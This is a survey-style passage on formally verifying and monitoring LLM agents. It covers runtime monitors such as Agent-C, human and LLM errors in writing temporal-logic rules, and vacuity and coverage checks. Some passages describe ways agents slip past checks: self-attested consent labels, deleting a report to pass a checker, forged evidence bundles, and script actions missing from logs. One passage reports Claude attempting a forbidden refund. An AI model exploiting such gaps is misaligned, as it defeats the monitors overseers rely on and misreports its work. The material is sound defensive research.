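A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports or blocks steps that break a specification. It does much the same job as the shields around learned controllers. In AgentSpec, one such system, each rule has a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by embodied agents, and that it takes milliseconds per rule.

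Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has rules that can also refer to the results of earlier actions and to the shop's database. One of them says, slightly simplified:

for every time t, if the agent opens order o at time t, then at some earlier time t′ < t it looked up a customer by email, and the result was the owner of o.

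When the language model proposes an action, Agent-C adds it to the log and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the log could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the language model has to propose something else. With open-weight language models, Agent-C does this while the language model is generating text. It discards the text of the rejected action and lets the language model continue from the point just before it. The companies behind GPT-5 and Claude do not provide the access this requires, so Agent-C sends those language models the whole prompt again.

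Kamath and colleagues prove that if the log complies with the rules before an action, it still complies afterwards. The proof is short because the program lets an action through only after the solver has approved it. If the solver runs out of time, the action is blocked. The guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. If the language model stops before taking the required action, the run ends in an error state, and the theorem about complete runs does not cover it.

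Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and on 34 added tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. Across all the tasks, GPT-5 followed the rules in 83.7 per cent on its own and in 100 per cent with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent. In one of the added tasks, a customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude attempted the refund, even though its instructions forbade it.

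The 100 per cent is what the theorem predicts if the software works correctly. It is more informative to ask how many ordinary tasks the agents completed within the rules:

| Language model | Tasks | Kept the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
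| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Agent-C helped Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three language models, the most, probably because Qwen3-32B broke so many rules on its own and gets another chance when Agent-C rejects an action. Even with Agent-C, all three models failed more than half of the airline tasks.

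Kamath and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec, and the agent kept to the rules in 84 per cent of ordinary shop tasks and 79 per cent of airline tasks. They say that AgentSpec can't express conditions on the data the tools hold, such as who owns an order. They wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. With AgentSpec, the agent completed 38.7 per cent of the airline tasks within the rules, slightly more than the 35.8 per cent it completed with Agent-C.

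### Verified policies and predicted violations

A monitor can correctly enforce a badly written rule. VeriGuard, a system from Google, addresses part of this problem by checking the rules. According to Dantas and colleagues, it generates a policy before the agent starts work, proves that the policy meets a formal contract, and then uses the policy to screen the agent's actions. Suppose the shop's policy has grown to include exceptions for gift cards, disputed orders and manager approvals. The contract might require only that no payment goes to an unidentified customer. If two of the exceptions together allow such a payment, the proof fails and the shop can fix the policy before it loses any money. NVIDIA's OpenShell software does something similar for permissions. It runs each agent in a sandbox, has a supervisor outside the agent check outgoing requests, and includes a prover that verifies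 which permissions a policy grants.

ProbGuard tries to predict violations. It learns a Markov chain, which is a transition system with a probability on each step, from records of earlier runs. It then uses the chain to estimate the chance that the current run will end in a violation. Suppose that customers refused to identify themselves in 20 per cent of past conversations, and that the agent broke a rule in 30 per cent of those conversations and in no others. The estimated risk is then 6 per cent at the start and 30 per cent after a refusal. A monitor with a 10 per cent threshold would give a warning at the refusal, before the agent has proposed anything wrong.

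Dantas and colleagues report that in driving tests ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. In household tasks it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 per cent, while the agents completed 80 per cent of their tasks. ProbGuard estimates its probabilities from past runs, so they may no longer be accurate if the shop switches to a new language model or attracts a different kind of customer.

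### Which properties fit

These methods suit properties that a program can evaluate from a log of actions. Examples include rules about order, such as "check before refund", and permissions, such as which accounts an agent may open.

Rules about data flow fit as well if the monitor can follow a piece of data from one action to the next. Li and colleagues give an example from software that processes video for self-driving cars. One tool estimates how the camera itself moved, and another uses that estimate to mark moving objects. The rule is

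G (needs_check(x) and use(x) implies checked(x) at some earlier time).

In the run described, the agent checked the final result but never the estimate. The formula requires x to be the same item throughout, so checking the result does not count as checking the estimate. A monitor that looked at one action at a time would have missed this fault, because every action was allowed and the result had the right format.

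The monitor VIGIL found 95.8 per cent of the violations in 152 labelled runs, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. It uses a solver, so the errors presumably arise earlier, when software turns raw logs into facts and English rules into formulas. VIGIL assumes that the log is complete, but if an agent runs a script, the log omits anything the script does without calling a tool.

Honesty is much harder to specify. Xavier and colleagues exclude the truthfulness of a language model's text from what Agentproof checks. For a belief-desire-intention program, one could write G (says p implies B_agent p), meaning that the agent says only what it believes, and a tool could check this against the program's list of beliefs, but a language model has no such list. The shop could ask a second language model to label each reply honest or dishonest, but the proof would cover only those labels. Language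 models can be poor judges even of simpler rules. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against rules in English, with Qwen3-32B on the shop tasks. The agent kept to the rules in 77 per cent of tasks, but completed only 10 per cent of tasks without breaking a rule, fewer than with no guard.

Harm is also hard to specify formally, because it depends on what happens after the action. A message can go to the right customer at the right time and still contain dangerous medical advice. Engineers can list actions they expect to be harmful, such as deleting an account, and use a monitor to block them, but the list covers only the harms they anticipated.

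### When the agent supplies the label

A rule about order can also fail to protect anyone if the agent decides when its labels are true. The τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit consent before certain changes. A customer's "yes" is only text in a conversation, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, action_confirmed, which does nothing except record the customer's approval in the log. Agent-C can then enforce

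(not change) W action_confirmed.

The language model decides when to call this tool. If it misreads a hesitant reply as consent, or calls the tool without asking, the log still contains the approval and the formula is true. Agent-C therefore guarantees only that the agent reports consent before making a change. To conclude that the customer actually consented, we must also assume that the language model reports consent correctly, but the proof was supposed to require no assumptions about the model.

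Bhardwaj and colleagues call this kind of fault self-attestation, because the agent being checked supplies the value that the check tests. The remedy is to take the value from a source the agent cannot control, since a stricter formula would still test a value the agent supplied. In their design, each step has a separate checker that the agent cannot alter, and a step counts as finished only when the log contains that checker's verdict, whatever the agent reports. The shop could likewise show the customer a button that writes the approval directly to the log, and the payment program could read the result of the identity check from a database that the agent cannot edit.

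An audit of their own software still found three checks of this kind. One tested a platform's installation policy against a stand-in for the platform instead of the platform itself. The three checks were in parts of the software that shared no code, so this mistake seems easy to make even for people who are looking for it.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

Suppose a monitor blocks 94 per cent of the unsafe actions an agent proposes, and the agent proposes ten during a task. If the monitor is equally likely to block each one, independently of the others, the chance that it blocks all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 per cent. Even if it does, the agent may not have done what the user asked. Dantas and colleagues therefore distinguish action-level safety, the share of unsafe actions that a system blocks, from task-level safety, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without any violation.

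*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of checking agents' actions on τ-bench, using two small open language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the strictest design, the same model that ran the agent also checked its actions against rules in the prompt. At best, checking intercepted 94 per cent of non-compliant actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed under 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a blocked action, they rarely found an acceptable way to finish. Designs with a checker used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) as those without one.

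The agents rarely completed tasks safely, even when no checker blocked their actions, and the checker did little to help. Without a checker, they completed between 0 and 2.6 per cent of tasks safely. With the strictest checker, they completed between 0 and 4.7 per cent safely. The rate was slightly higher with this checker in three of the four combinations of language model and task type, and unchanged in the fourth. Dantas and colleagues list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the rate of safe success, but the figures do not support that wording.

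The 94 per cent figure, which comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, is also hard to interpret. With the strictest checker, that agent completed 21.5 per cent of the tasks, but a separate audit program found violations in nearly all of those, so only 0.6 per cent of the tasks were completed without a violation. A checker that missed only 6 per cent of unsafe actions should have left more. The checker and the audit program probably counted different things as violations.

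Agent-C's results on the same benchmark show that an agent can still complete tasks when a checker blocks some of its actions. The checker is a solver with access to the database, and Qwen3-32B completed 53 per cent of shop tasks within the rules. Kamath and colleagues used different language models and their own encoding of the rules, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. But both give reason to report completed tasks alongside blocked actions.

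### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rated how certain the evidence was for nine of the field's main claims. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the 100 per cent conformance of systems such as Agent-C and AgentSpec, Agentproof's speed, ProbGuard's early warnings, and the gap between blocked actions and safe tasks. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. The other two claims, rated "moderate", are that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a broad safety test, and that language models usually write grammatically correct temporal logic, though a grammatical formula may still have the wrong meaning.

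These ratings apply to measurements. Independent replication doesn't make a theorem more certain, so Agent-C's proof that permitted actions comply with its rules depends only on whether its steps are valid. How many tasks an agent can complete under those rules has to be measured, and the low rating is a fair reason to be cautious about those measurements.

When Dantas and colleagues repeated their review's search to test how consistently they had selected studies, they found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. They also report that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long programming task can involve hundreds.

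## Can people and language models write down the property that is meant?

Model checkers and runtime monitors prove or enforce the property that a formula expresses, which may not be the property its writer intended. The two properties can differ even when the formula translates a short English sentence, because English leaves open details that the writer must specify in a formula.

### One sentence, three formulas

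Suppose a factory has the rule "after an alarm the robot must stop". An engineer could reasonably write any of these formulas:

- Eventual stop: G (alarm implies F stopped). After any alarm, the robot stops sooner or later.
- Immediate stop: G (alarm implies X stopped). In the state right after any alarm, the robot is at a standstill.
- Permanent stop: G (alarm implies F G stopped). After any alarm, the robot sooner or later stops for good.

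Two paths are enough to tell all three apart. On both, a single alarm sounds while the robot is moving.

| Path | Eventual stop | Immediate stop | Permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm, stopped, moving, moving, … | True | True | False |
| alarm, moving, stopped, stopped, … | True | False | True |

Of the three formulas, only permanent stop is false on the path where the robot drives off again, and only immediate stop is false on the path where it stops late.

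The factory may want none of these. If the robot has to halt at once and stay halted, both paths are unacceptable, and the right formula is G (alarm implies X G stopped). A robot that is already standing still when the alarm sounds also satisfies the eventual-stop formula even if it drives off straight afterwards, because F includes the present moment.

### How often people get temporal logic wrong

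In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who had already learned some LTL. The project began after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. In the first round, 90 students wrote and answered questions, which revealed likely misunderstandings. Later rounds tested for these with short questions about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given path satisfied a formula.

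| Participants | Number | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022, thinking aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and anyone who wants to verify a system has to write one. The researchers did better than the students, but experience may not explain the whole difference, because each researcher answered only two of the writing questions, and some of these were worded more clearly than the students' versions. Participants also had no tool for checking what their formulas meant, and such a tool might have caught some errors.

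These were some of the commonest misreadings:

| Formula | What it means | What people take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| red implies X green | If red is on in the first state, green is on in the next | Green follows red every time |
| red U green | Green comes on at some point, and red is on until then | Red may stay on forever without green |
| red U green | As above, and red may stay on afterwards | Red goes off when green comes on |
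| F (red and X G (not red)) | Red comes on at least once and at some point goes off for good | Red is on in exactly one state |
| red and green | Both are on now | Red is on now and green is on next |

When people wrote formulas, their most frequent mistake was the one in the first row, assuming an "always" that isn't there. In the refund example, someone might write "refund implies X closed" and forget the G. That formula is evaluated only at the start state, where no refund ever happens, so the refund agent satisfies it whatever the agent does later.

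Four of the researchers wrote the wrong formula for "exactly one state". Their formula allows red to come on any number of times, as long as there is a last time. A correct version is (not red) U (red and X G (not red)), which requires red to stay off after the first state in which it is on.

The word "until" is hard to formalize because its English meaning varies. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot that won't leave the dock until its battery is full with one whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most listeners would expect the motor to turn off on arrival, but wouldn't expect the robot to leave the dock the moment its battery is full. The formula "motor U arrived" allows the motor to keep running after arrival. Ruling that out requires "motor U (arrived and not motor)".

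People also add operators they don't need, as in (G red) U (not red). Greenman and colleagues, specialists writing about such mistakes, wrongly describe this formula as unsatisfiable. It is true on any path where red is off at the start, because the left side of "until" only has to hold before the right side does.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, report similar errors among users of the LTL Tutor, a free practice website. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23 per cent wrong. The assumed "always" accounted for 29 per cent of the wrong answers.

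### Judging whether a specification is good enough

A manager who approves a specification has to decide whether every behaviour it allows would be acceptable, which is a different task from the engineer's task of writing it. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

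Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to answer "valid". When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they had found it. Wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous error in a real project, because it means approving a specification that allows an accident.

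The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on people.

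Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve performance by making people work through examples. Some of their 55 participants had to draw paths that satisfied the specification before they answered, and some of these also got automatic feedback on whether their paths satisfied it. Accuracy was 62 per cent without drawing, 66 per cent with drawing and 67 per cent with drawing and feedback. These differences were not statistically significant, although the people who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The overall average of 65 per cent is not directly comparable with the 45 per cent in the earlier study, because this time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

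### Translation by language models

People who find formulas hard to write may prefer to describe the requirement in English and let a language model translate it. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, tested several language models on this task, using sentences from textbooks, research papers and their own collection. The models were better at the grammar of LTL than at its meaning. More detailed prompts generally helped, and asking for the formula as Python code improved results substantially. In Python, the model builds the formula from nested pieces, roughly like `Always(Implies(alarm, Eventually(stopped)))`, so it has to make explicit what each operator applies to.

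That may be why it helps, because the commonest error in a test on 56 security requirements was to apply a temporal operator to the wrong part of the sentence. For example, a misplaced bracket turns eventual stop into

(G alarm) implies F stopped.

This formula requires the robot to stop only if the alarm sounds in every state. If the alarm sounds once and then falls silent, the formula is true even if the robot never stops.

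Nearly all the general-purpose language models did worse with operators that refer to the past, such as "since". Security policies often use these operators, which make some rules shorter but don't let LTL express anything new. The refund rule, for instance, becomes "whenever there is a refund, there has been a check".

A language model can also choose the wrong basic propositions. Given the sentence "the customer is identified and the order is paid", it might invent a single proposition for the whole sentence. If the verified model has separate labels for "identified" and "paid", a tool can't evaluate the resulting formula on that model.

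Similar errors occur in other formal languages. In September 2025, Prasad, Austen and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a text pattern that recognises dates in the order day, month, year (*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*). GPT-5's pattern allows the first number to go up to 12 and the second up to 31, so it rejects 25-12-2025 and accepts 12-25-2025. GPT-5 added a warning about a different problem, that the pattern didn't check whether each combination of day and month exists.

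Robots and other agents often use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem file lists objects, starting facts and a goal, and a program called a planner looks for actions that lead from the starting facts to the goal. If a translation into PDDL omits the fact that a door is locked, the file is still valid, but the planner may return a plan that fails at the door. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. These figures date from the time of GPT-4o, released in 2024, and current models are far more capable. But Danso and colleagues' results show that the gap between valid grammar and correct meaning still existed in 2026.

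### Checking a formula when there is no right answer to compare it with

Benchmarks usually supply a reference formula for each sentence. A model checker can test whether any path satisfies one formula but not the other. If no path does, the two are equivalent, however different they look. If they differ, the model checker can test whether one implies the other, which shows whether the translation is too strict or too loose. For example, permanent stop implies eventual stop, so a language model that wrote the first when the reference was the second was too strict. These tests work only if both formulas use the same basic propositions, which is why Danso and colleagues gave the language models a fixed list of them in their main translation tests.

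A reference formula may also represent only one of several reasonable readings. When Greenman and colleagues wrote "Blue will turn on", they meant F blue, which is true if the light is already on. Some participants took it to mean that the light is off now and comes on later, which fits the English equally well. Success tests for robots have similar faults. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which about a quarter of failed robot tasks involved a success condition missing from the instructions or a test that contradicted them.

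In ordinary work there is no reference formula to check a translation against, since anyone who had one wouldn't need the translation. The computer scientist Alan Perlis said that one "can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means". Someone who knows what the rule is for has to judge the translated formula, and the studies of human readers suggest that this person shouldn't have to rely on the formula alone.

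### Asking about examples

Prasad, Austen and colleagues built PICK, a tool that asks users about concrete cases. A language model first produces candidate formulas, typically about four. PICK then searches for paths that some candidates allow and others forbid, and asks the user to accept or reject each path, so the user doesn't need to look at a formula.

For the alarm rule, PICK could show the two paths from the table above. Accepting the path where the robot stops at once and then drives off counts as a vote against permanent stop. Rejecting the path where it stops late counts as a vote against both eventual stop and permanent stop. By default, PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it, so it would drop permanent stop and ask about more paths to decide between eventual stop and immediate stop. A user who wants the robot to stop at once and stay still would keep rejecting paths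 until no candidate was left, which is also useful because it shows that none of the formulas is right.

In user studies with text patterns and access-control policies, people chose more accurately with PICK than by inspecting the candidates directly. For LTL, novices using PICK did as well as people with training. Prasad and colleagues report that participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 judgements for three candidates and 13 for nine. These results are the best evidence so far that people can check a temporal specification without learning the logic. They also fit the earlier results, since PICK finds the awkward cases that Siu's participants apparently didn't look for.

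Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use the same idea on a much larger scale. Their program starts from all formulas up to a certain size, in some cases several million, and discards those that disagree with the user's answers. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The program's current guess is

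G (pickup implies F X deliver),

which requires only that some delivery follows each pickup. It asks about the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver". This satisfies the guess, but the user rejects it because the robot picked up a second object too early. The program then moves on to

G (pickup implies X ((not pickup) U deliver)),

which is the right formula.

The program found the intended formula for all 36 test specifications when it compared every remaining candidate. On average it needed 6.2 questions beyond an initial ten examples. Roy and Huang also prove that the program always succeeds if the intended formula is within the size limit and the answers are correct. But a simulated teacher gave the answers in these tests, and people make mistakes. In early trials of PICK, where a single vote removed a candidate, many participants eliminated every candidate, so PICK now requires two votes.

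### Clarifying questions, second opinions and patterns

nl2spec, a translation tool from 2023, shows users which formula it has assigned to each fragment of a sentence, so they can correct one fragment's translation without rewriting the whole formula. This is useful when it is unclear which words belong together, although some ambiguities are harmless. For example, "a holds until b holds or always a holds" could mean (a U b) or G a, or it could mean a U (b or G a), but both are equivalent to a W b. An equivalence check can identify such cases, so the user doesn't have to choose between the readings.

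Users of Roy and Huang's program also answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether an example lacks something required. In the delivery example, one answer reduced the number of paths the user had to judge from 20 to 16. Across their experiments, correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. Wrong hints did no lasting harm as long as the program used them only to decide which formulas to try first. These results also come from the simulated teacher, so they don't show how well people answer such questions.

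Two engineers or two language models can also formalise the same requirement independently, and a tool can then search for a path on which their formulas differ. Any difference exposes a mistake or an ambiguity. Agreement is weaker evidence, since people tend to make the same mistakes. Two of the four researchers who misread "exactly one state" would have confirmed each other's formula. PICK can reduce this risk by adding candidate formulas that contain known misreadings, such as a missing G. The user then sees a path that separates the candidates even if every language model made the same error.

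Engineers can also start from a catalogue of specification patterns. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues compiled the best-known one in the 1990s from formulas that people had used in practice. The "response" pattern, G (p implies F q), means that q follows every p, and the "precedence" pattern, (not q) W p, means that q never comes before the first p. A pattern helps with brackets and operators, but the user still has to pick the right pattern. For example, the faulty deployment rule in Agentproof uses the response pattern where it needed the precedence pattern. The catalogue shows which kinds of requirement are common, but not whether people who use it make fewer mistakes. Finding out would take a user study like those for PICK.

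## How do you find out that a specification holds for the wrong reason?

Model checkers give engineers a path to inspect when a formula is false, but most report only success when it is true. A mistake in the model or the formula can also produce a pass, so engineers have developed ways to examine passes as closely as failures.

Suppose the shop wants a receipt to follow every refund:

G (refund implies F receipt).

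The modeller adds a fifth state, "receipt sent", between "refund paid" and "closed". They also make payment depend on an open connection to the bank, but forget to include a step that opens it. As a result, "identity checked" leads only to "closed". No reachable state has the label "refund", so the formula is vacuously satisfied, and it would be true even if the agent had no code for sending receipts.

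### Replacing part of the formula

In 1997 Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published an automatic test for vacuity. The test replaces one part of a true formula to make the whole as hard to satisfy as possible, then checks the new formula. If the new formula is also true, the original part did not affect the first result.

Whether to replace a part of the formula with "true" or "false" depends on the part's polarity, which is positive inside an even number of negations and negative inside an odd number. Since "refund implies F receipt" is short for "(not refund) or F receipt", F receipt is positive and refund is negative. Replacing a positive part with "false", or a negative part with "true", gives the strictest formula. If that formula holds, the formula holds with anything in that place.

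| Formula | Faulty model | Working model |
|---|---|---|
| Original: G (refund implies F receipt) | True | True |
| "false" in place of F receipt: G (not refund) | True | False |
| "true" in place of refund: G F receipt | False | False |

In the faulty model, the second row shows that F receipt plays no part, so the tool gives a warning. In the working model, where the connection can open, the same check fails, and the model checker prints a counterexample to G (not refund):

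start, identity checked, refund paid, receipt sent, closed, closed, …

This path is a good sign because it contains a refund and satisfies the original formula, which is true on every path. Such a path is called a witness, and an engineer can read it to see whether the agent satisfies the rule in the way the shop intended.

Each replacement takes one more run of the model checker, so a formula with ten parts needs at most ten extra runs, each on a formula no longer than the original. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) recommend a vacuity check with every model-checking run.

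The test also finds mistakes in formulas, such as the missing "always" in "refund implies X closed". Replacing X closed with "false" gives "not refund", which is true at the start, so the tool reports that X closed is irrelevant.

Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure comes from one laboratory's work on circuits in the 1990s, so it may not apply to agents. Still, experienced teams got vacuous passes often enough to justify a few extra runs to check for them.

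### When the definitions disagree

Beer and colleagues' method covered a restricted set of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended it to CTL*, a logic that includes both LTL and CTL, and argued for examining formulas in finer detail. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi objected that Kupferman and Vardi had not considered whether the extra detail was practical or useful.

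Researchers also disagree about what it means for a fact to play no part. Their definitions agree on the receipt rule, where each fact occurs once, but can differ when a fact occurs more than once. For example, suppose a payment service has a single state, which is labelled "online" and leads back to itself. The formula G (online implies X online) means that a service that is online stays online. Under one definition, "online" plays no part if the formula stays true when any other formula replaces both occurrences of "online". This condition holds here because, in a one-state model, whatever is true now is also true at the next step.

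Suppose we now add a clock that ticks at every other step and does not affect the service. Replacing both occurrences of "online" with "tick" gives G (tick implies X tick), which is false. By this definition, "online" is now relevant, although the service has not changed.

*Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) avoids this by letting the replacement be true at any set of positions on the path, even one that no formula can describe. Choosing every other position makes the formula false with or without the clock, so "online" is relevant in both models.

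Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) showed in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that this repair works for LTL but not for logics that quantify over paths. The formula (A X p) or (A X (not p)) means that p has the same value in all possible next states. If there is only one next state, the formula holds no matter which states p is true in. If the modeller splits that next state into two copies with the same labels and futures, no CTL formula over the existing labels can distinguish the new model from the old one, but making p true in only one copy makes the formula false. Gurfinkel and Chechik therefore test the formula in every model that behaves the same way. For LTL, this is no harder than model checking, but for CTL in general it can take exponential time.

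Whether the extra precision is worth the wait depends on what engineers do with the warnings. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that engineers don't regard every vacuity as a problem, although Ben-David was one of the four who had reported that vacuous passes always revealed a problem. Suppose the shop's system runs indefinitely and emails each customer a daily statement that counts as a receipt. Then G F receipt is true, and a vacuity check reports that "refund" doesn't affect whether the receipt rule holds. The shop may be happy with that. Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on antecedent failure, where the situation that should trigger a rule never arises, as in the faulty refund model.

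### Changing the model

Unlike vacuity checks, which change the formula, coverage checks change the model. The tool flips one label in one state and checks whether any formula becomes false. If none does, the label is uncovered in that state, so the specification doesn't depend on its value there.

The working refund model satisfies both the receipt rule and the earlier rule that no refund comes before a check. Removing one label at a time gives these results:

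| Label removed | Receipt rule | (not refund) W checked |
|---|---|---|
| "checked" in identity checked | True | False |
| "receipt" in receipt sent | False | True |
| "refund" in refund paid | True | True |
| "closed" in closed | True | True |

The last two labels are uncovered. An agent that never pays a refund satisfies both rules, and so does one that never closes a request. The shop can cover these labels by adding F closed and E F refund, which requires a refund on at least one path.

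Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, report that coverage checks in industrial projects have found design errors that early verification missed. Checking every label separately would take far too long in a large system, so researchers have developed faster algorithms for finding uncovered parts.

An uncovered label doesn't always mean that a rule is missing. Suppose the agent sends one receipt by email and another by post. Either is enough to satisfy the receipt rule, so the rule still holds when one label is removed, and both labels are uncovered. The shop may have forgotten to ask for exactly one receipt, or it may want a second in case the first gets lost.

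Chockler and colleagues connect this to a puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so on the simplest account neither throw caused it to break. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, we also ask what would happen if other events were different. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on her throw.

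The same idea gives each label a degree of responsibility for the truth of a formula. Let k be the smallest number of other labels one has to flip, while keeping the formula true, before its truth depends on the label in question. The degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1).

A single receipt has k = 0 and a degree of 1, which is the same as being covered. With two receipts, each matters only once the other is removed, so each has a degree of 1/2. With a hundred, each has a degree of 1/100. A label has a degree of 0 if no set of changes makes it matter.

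This helps engineers who deliberately build in backups. A degree of 1 means there is a single point of failure, while 1/100 suggests more copies than necessary. An ordinary coverage check would report the labels as uncovered in both the two-receipt and the hundred-receipt systems.

### Testing the checker

Engineers call a deliberate change of this kind a mutation, and they can also use mutations to test the programs that check an agent's work. A checker that passes a report when it finds no errors may also pass when the report is missing, so an agent can finish the task by deleting the report. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checkers with this kind of fault in their own catalogue of agent tasks, in code that had already passed review and shipped.

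One checker was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known sources, so if an agent invented a case in a source that wasn't on the list, the checker missed the citation and passed the document. Requiring the document to exist would not fix this, because it already existed. The checker needs to find every citation, including those to sources that aren't on its list.

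After repairing the checkers, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the checkers rejected all 209. When the team then damaged work in new ways, the checkers wrongly accepted 23.3 per cent of it. The first result was so good because the team had used the same collection of damaged work to guide the repairs.

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a program that checks evidence for published claims about AI agents. An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, submitted a claim of 9,999 results when the evidence contained only 3, and replaced a file with the word "null". The program passed the claim because it had nothing to compare and so found no mismatch.

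After fixing this fault, Hill deleted the program's 112 rejection statements one at a time and reran its tests. Every test still passed for 75 of the deletions. Four more forgeries turned up, but fixing them barely improved the result, and the tests then detected 39 of 119 deletions. Writing a test for each rejection raised this to 112 of 119. Hill's study covers a single program, but it shows why fixing known faults is a poor substitute for testing whether each check can fail.

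### Checks that need no model

Engineers can find some mistakes by checking the formulas before anyone builds a model. In *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (2015), Barnat, Bauch and colleagues developed such checks and tried them on industrial requirements with the aerospace company Honeywell.

A consistency check searches for a path on which all the requirements are true. If no such path exists, no system can meet them all. Barnat and colleagues' tool then finds every minimal set of conflicting requirements, so engineers don't have to search a long document for the two or three sentences responsible.

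At the other extreme, a formula that is true on every possible path requires nothing. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people to formalise this requirement: at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One person with a background in formal logic wrote

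F[0,30] (speed > 100 implies G[0,20] (speed > 100)).

The formula "at some moment in the first 30 seconds, speed above 100 implies that the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds" is always true, even for a parked car. If the speed is 100 or less at some moment in those 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment, so the formula is true. If the speed is above 100 throughout, the implication is true at the start, because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. Replacing "implies" with "and" gives the intended requirement. A tool can detect the fault by finding that no path makes the formula false.

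The tool must also account for how conditions relate to each other. "Speed above 100 implies speed above 80" is always true, but a tool that treats the two conditions as unrelated will miss this. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore convert such conditions into ones that cannot overlap before running the check.

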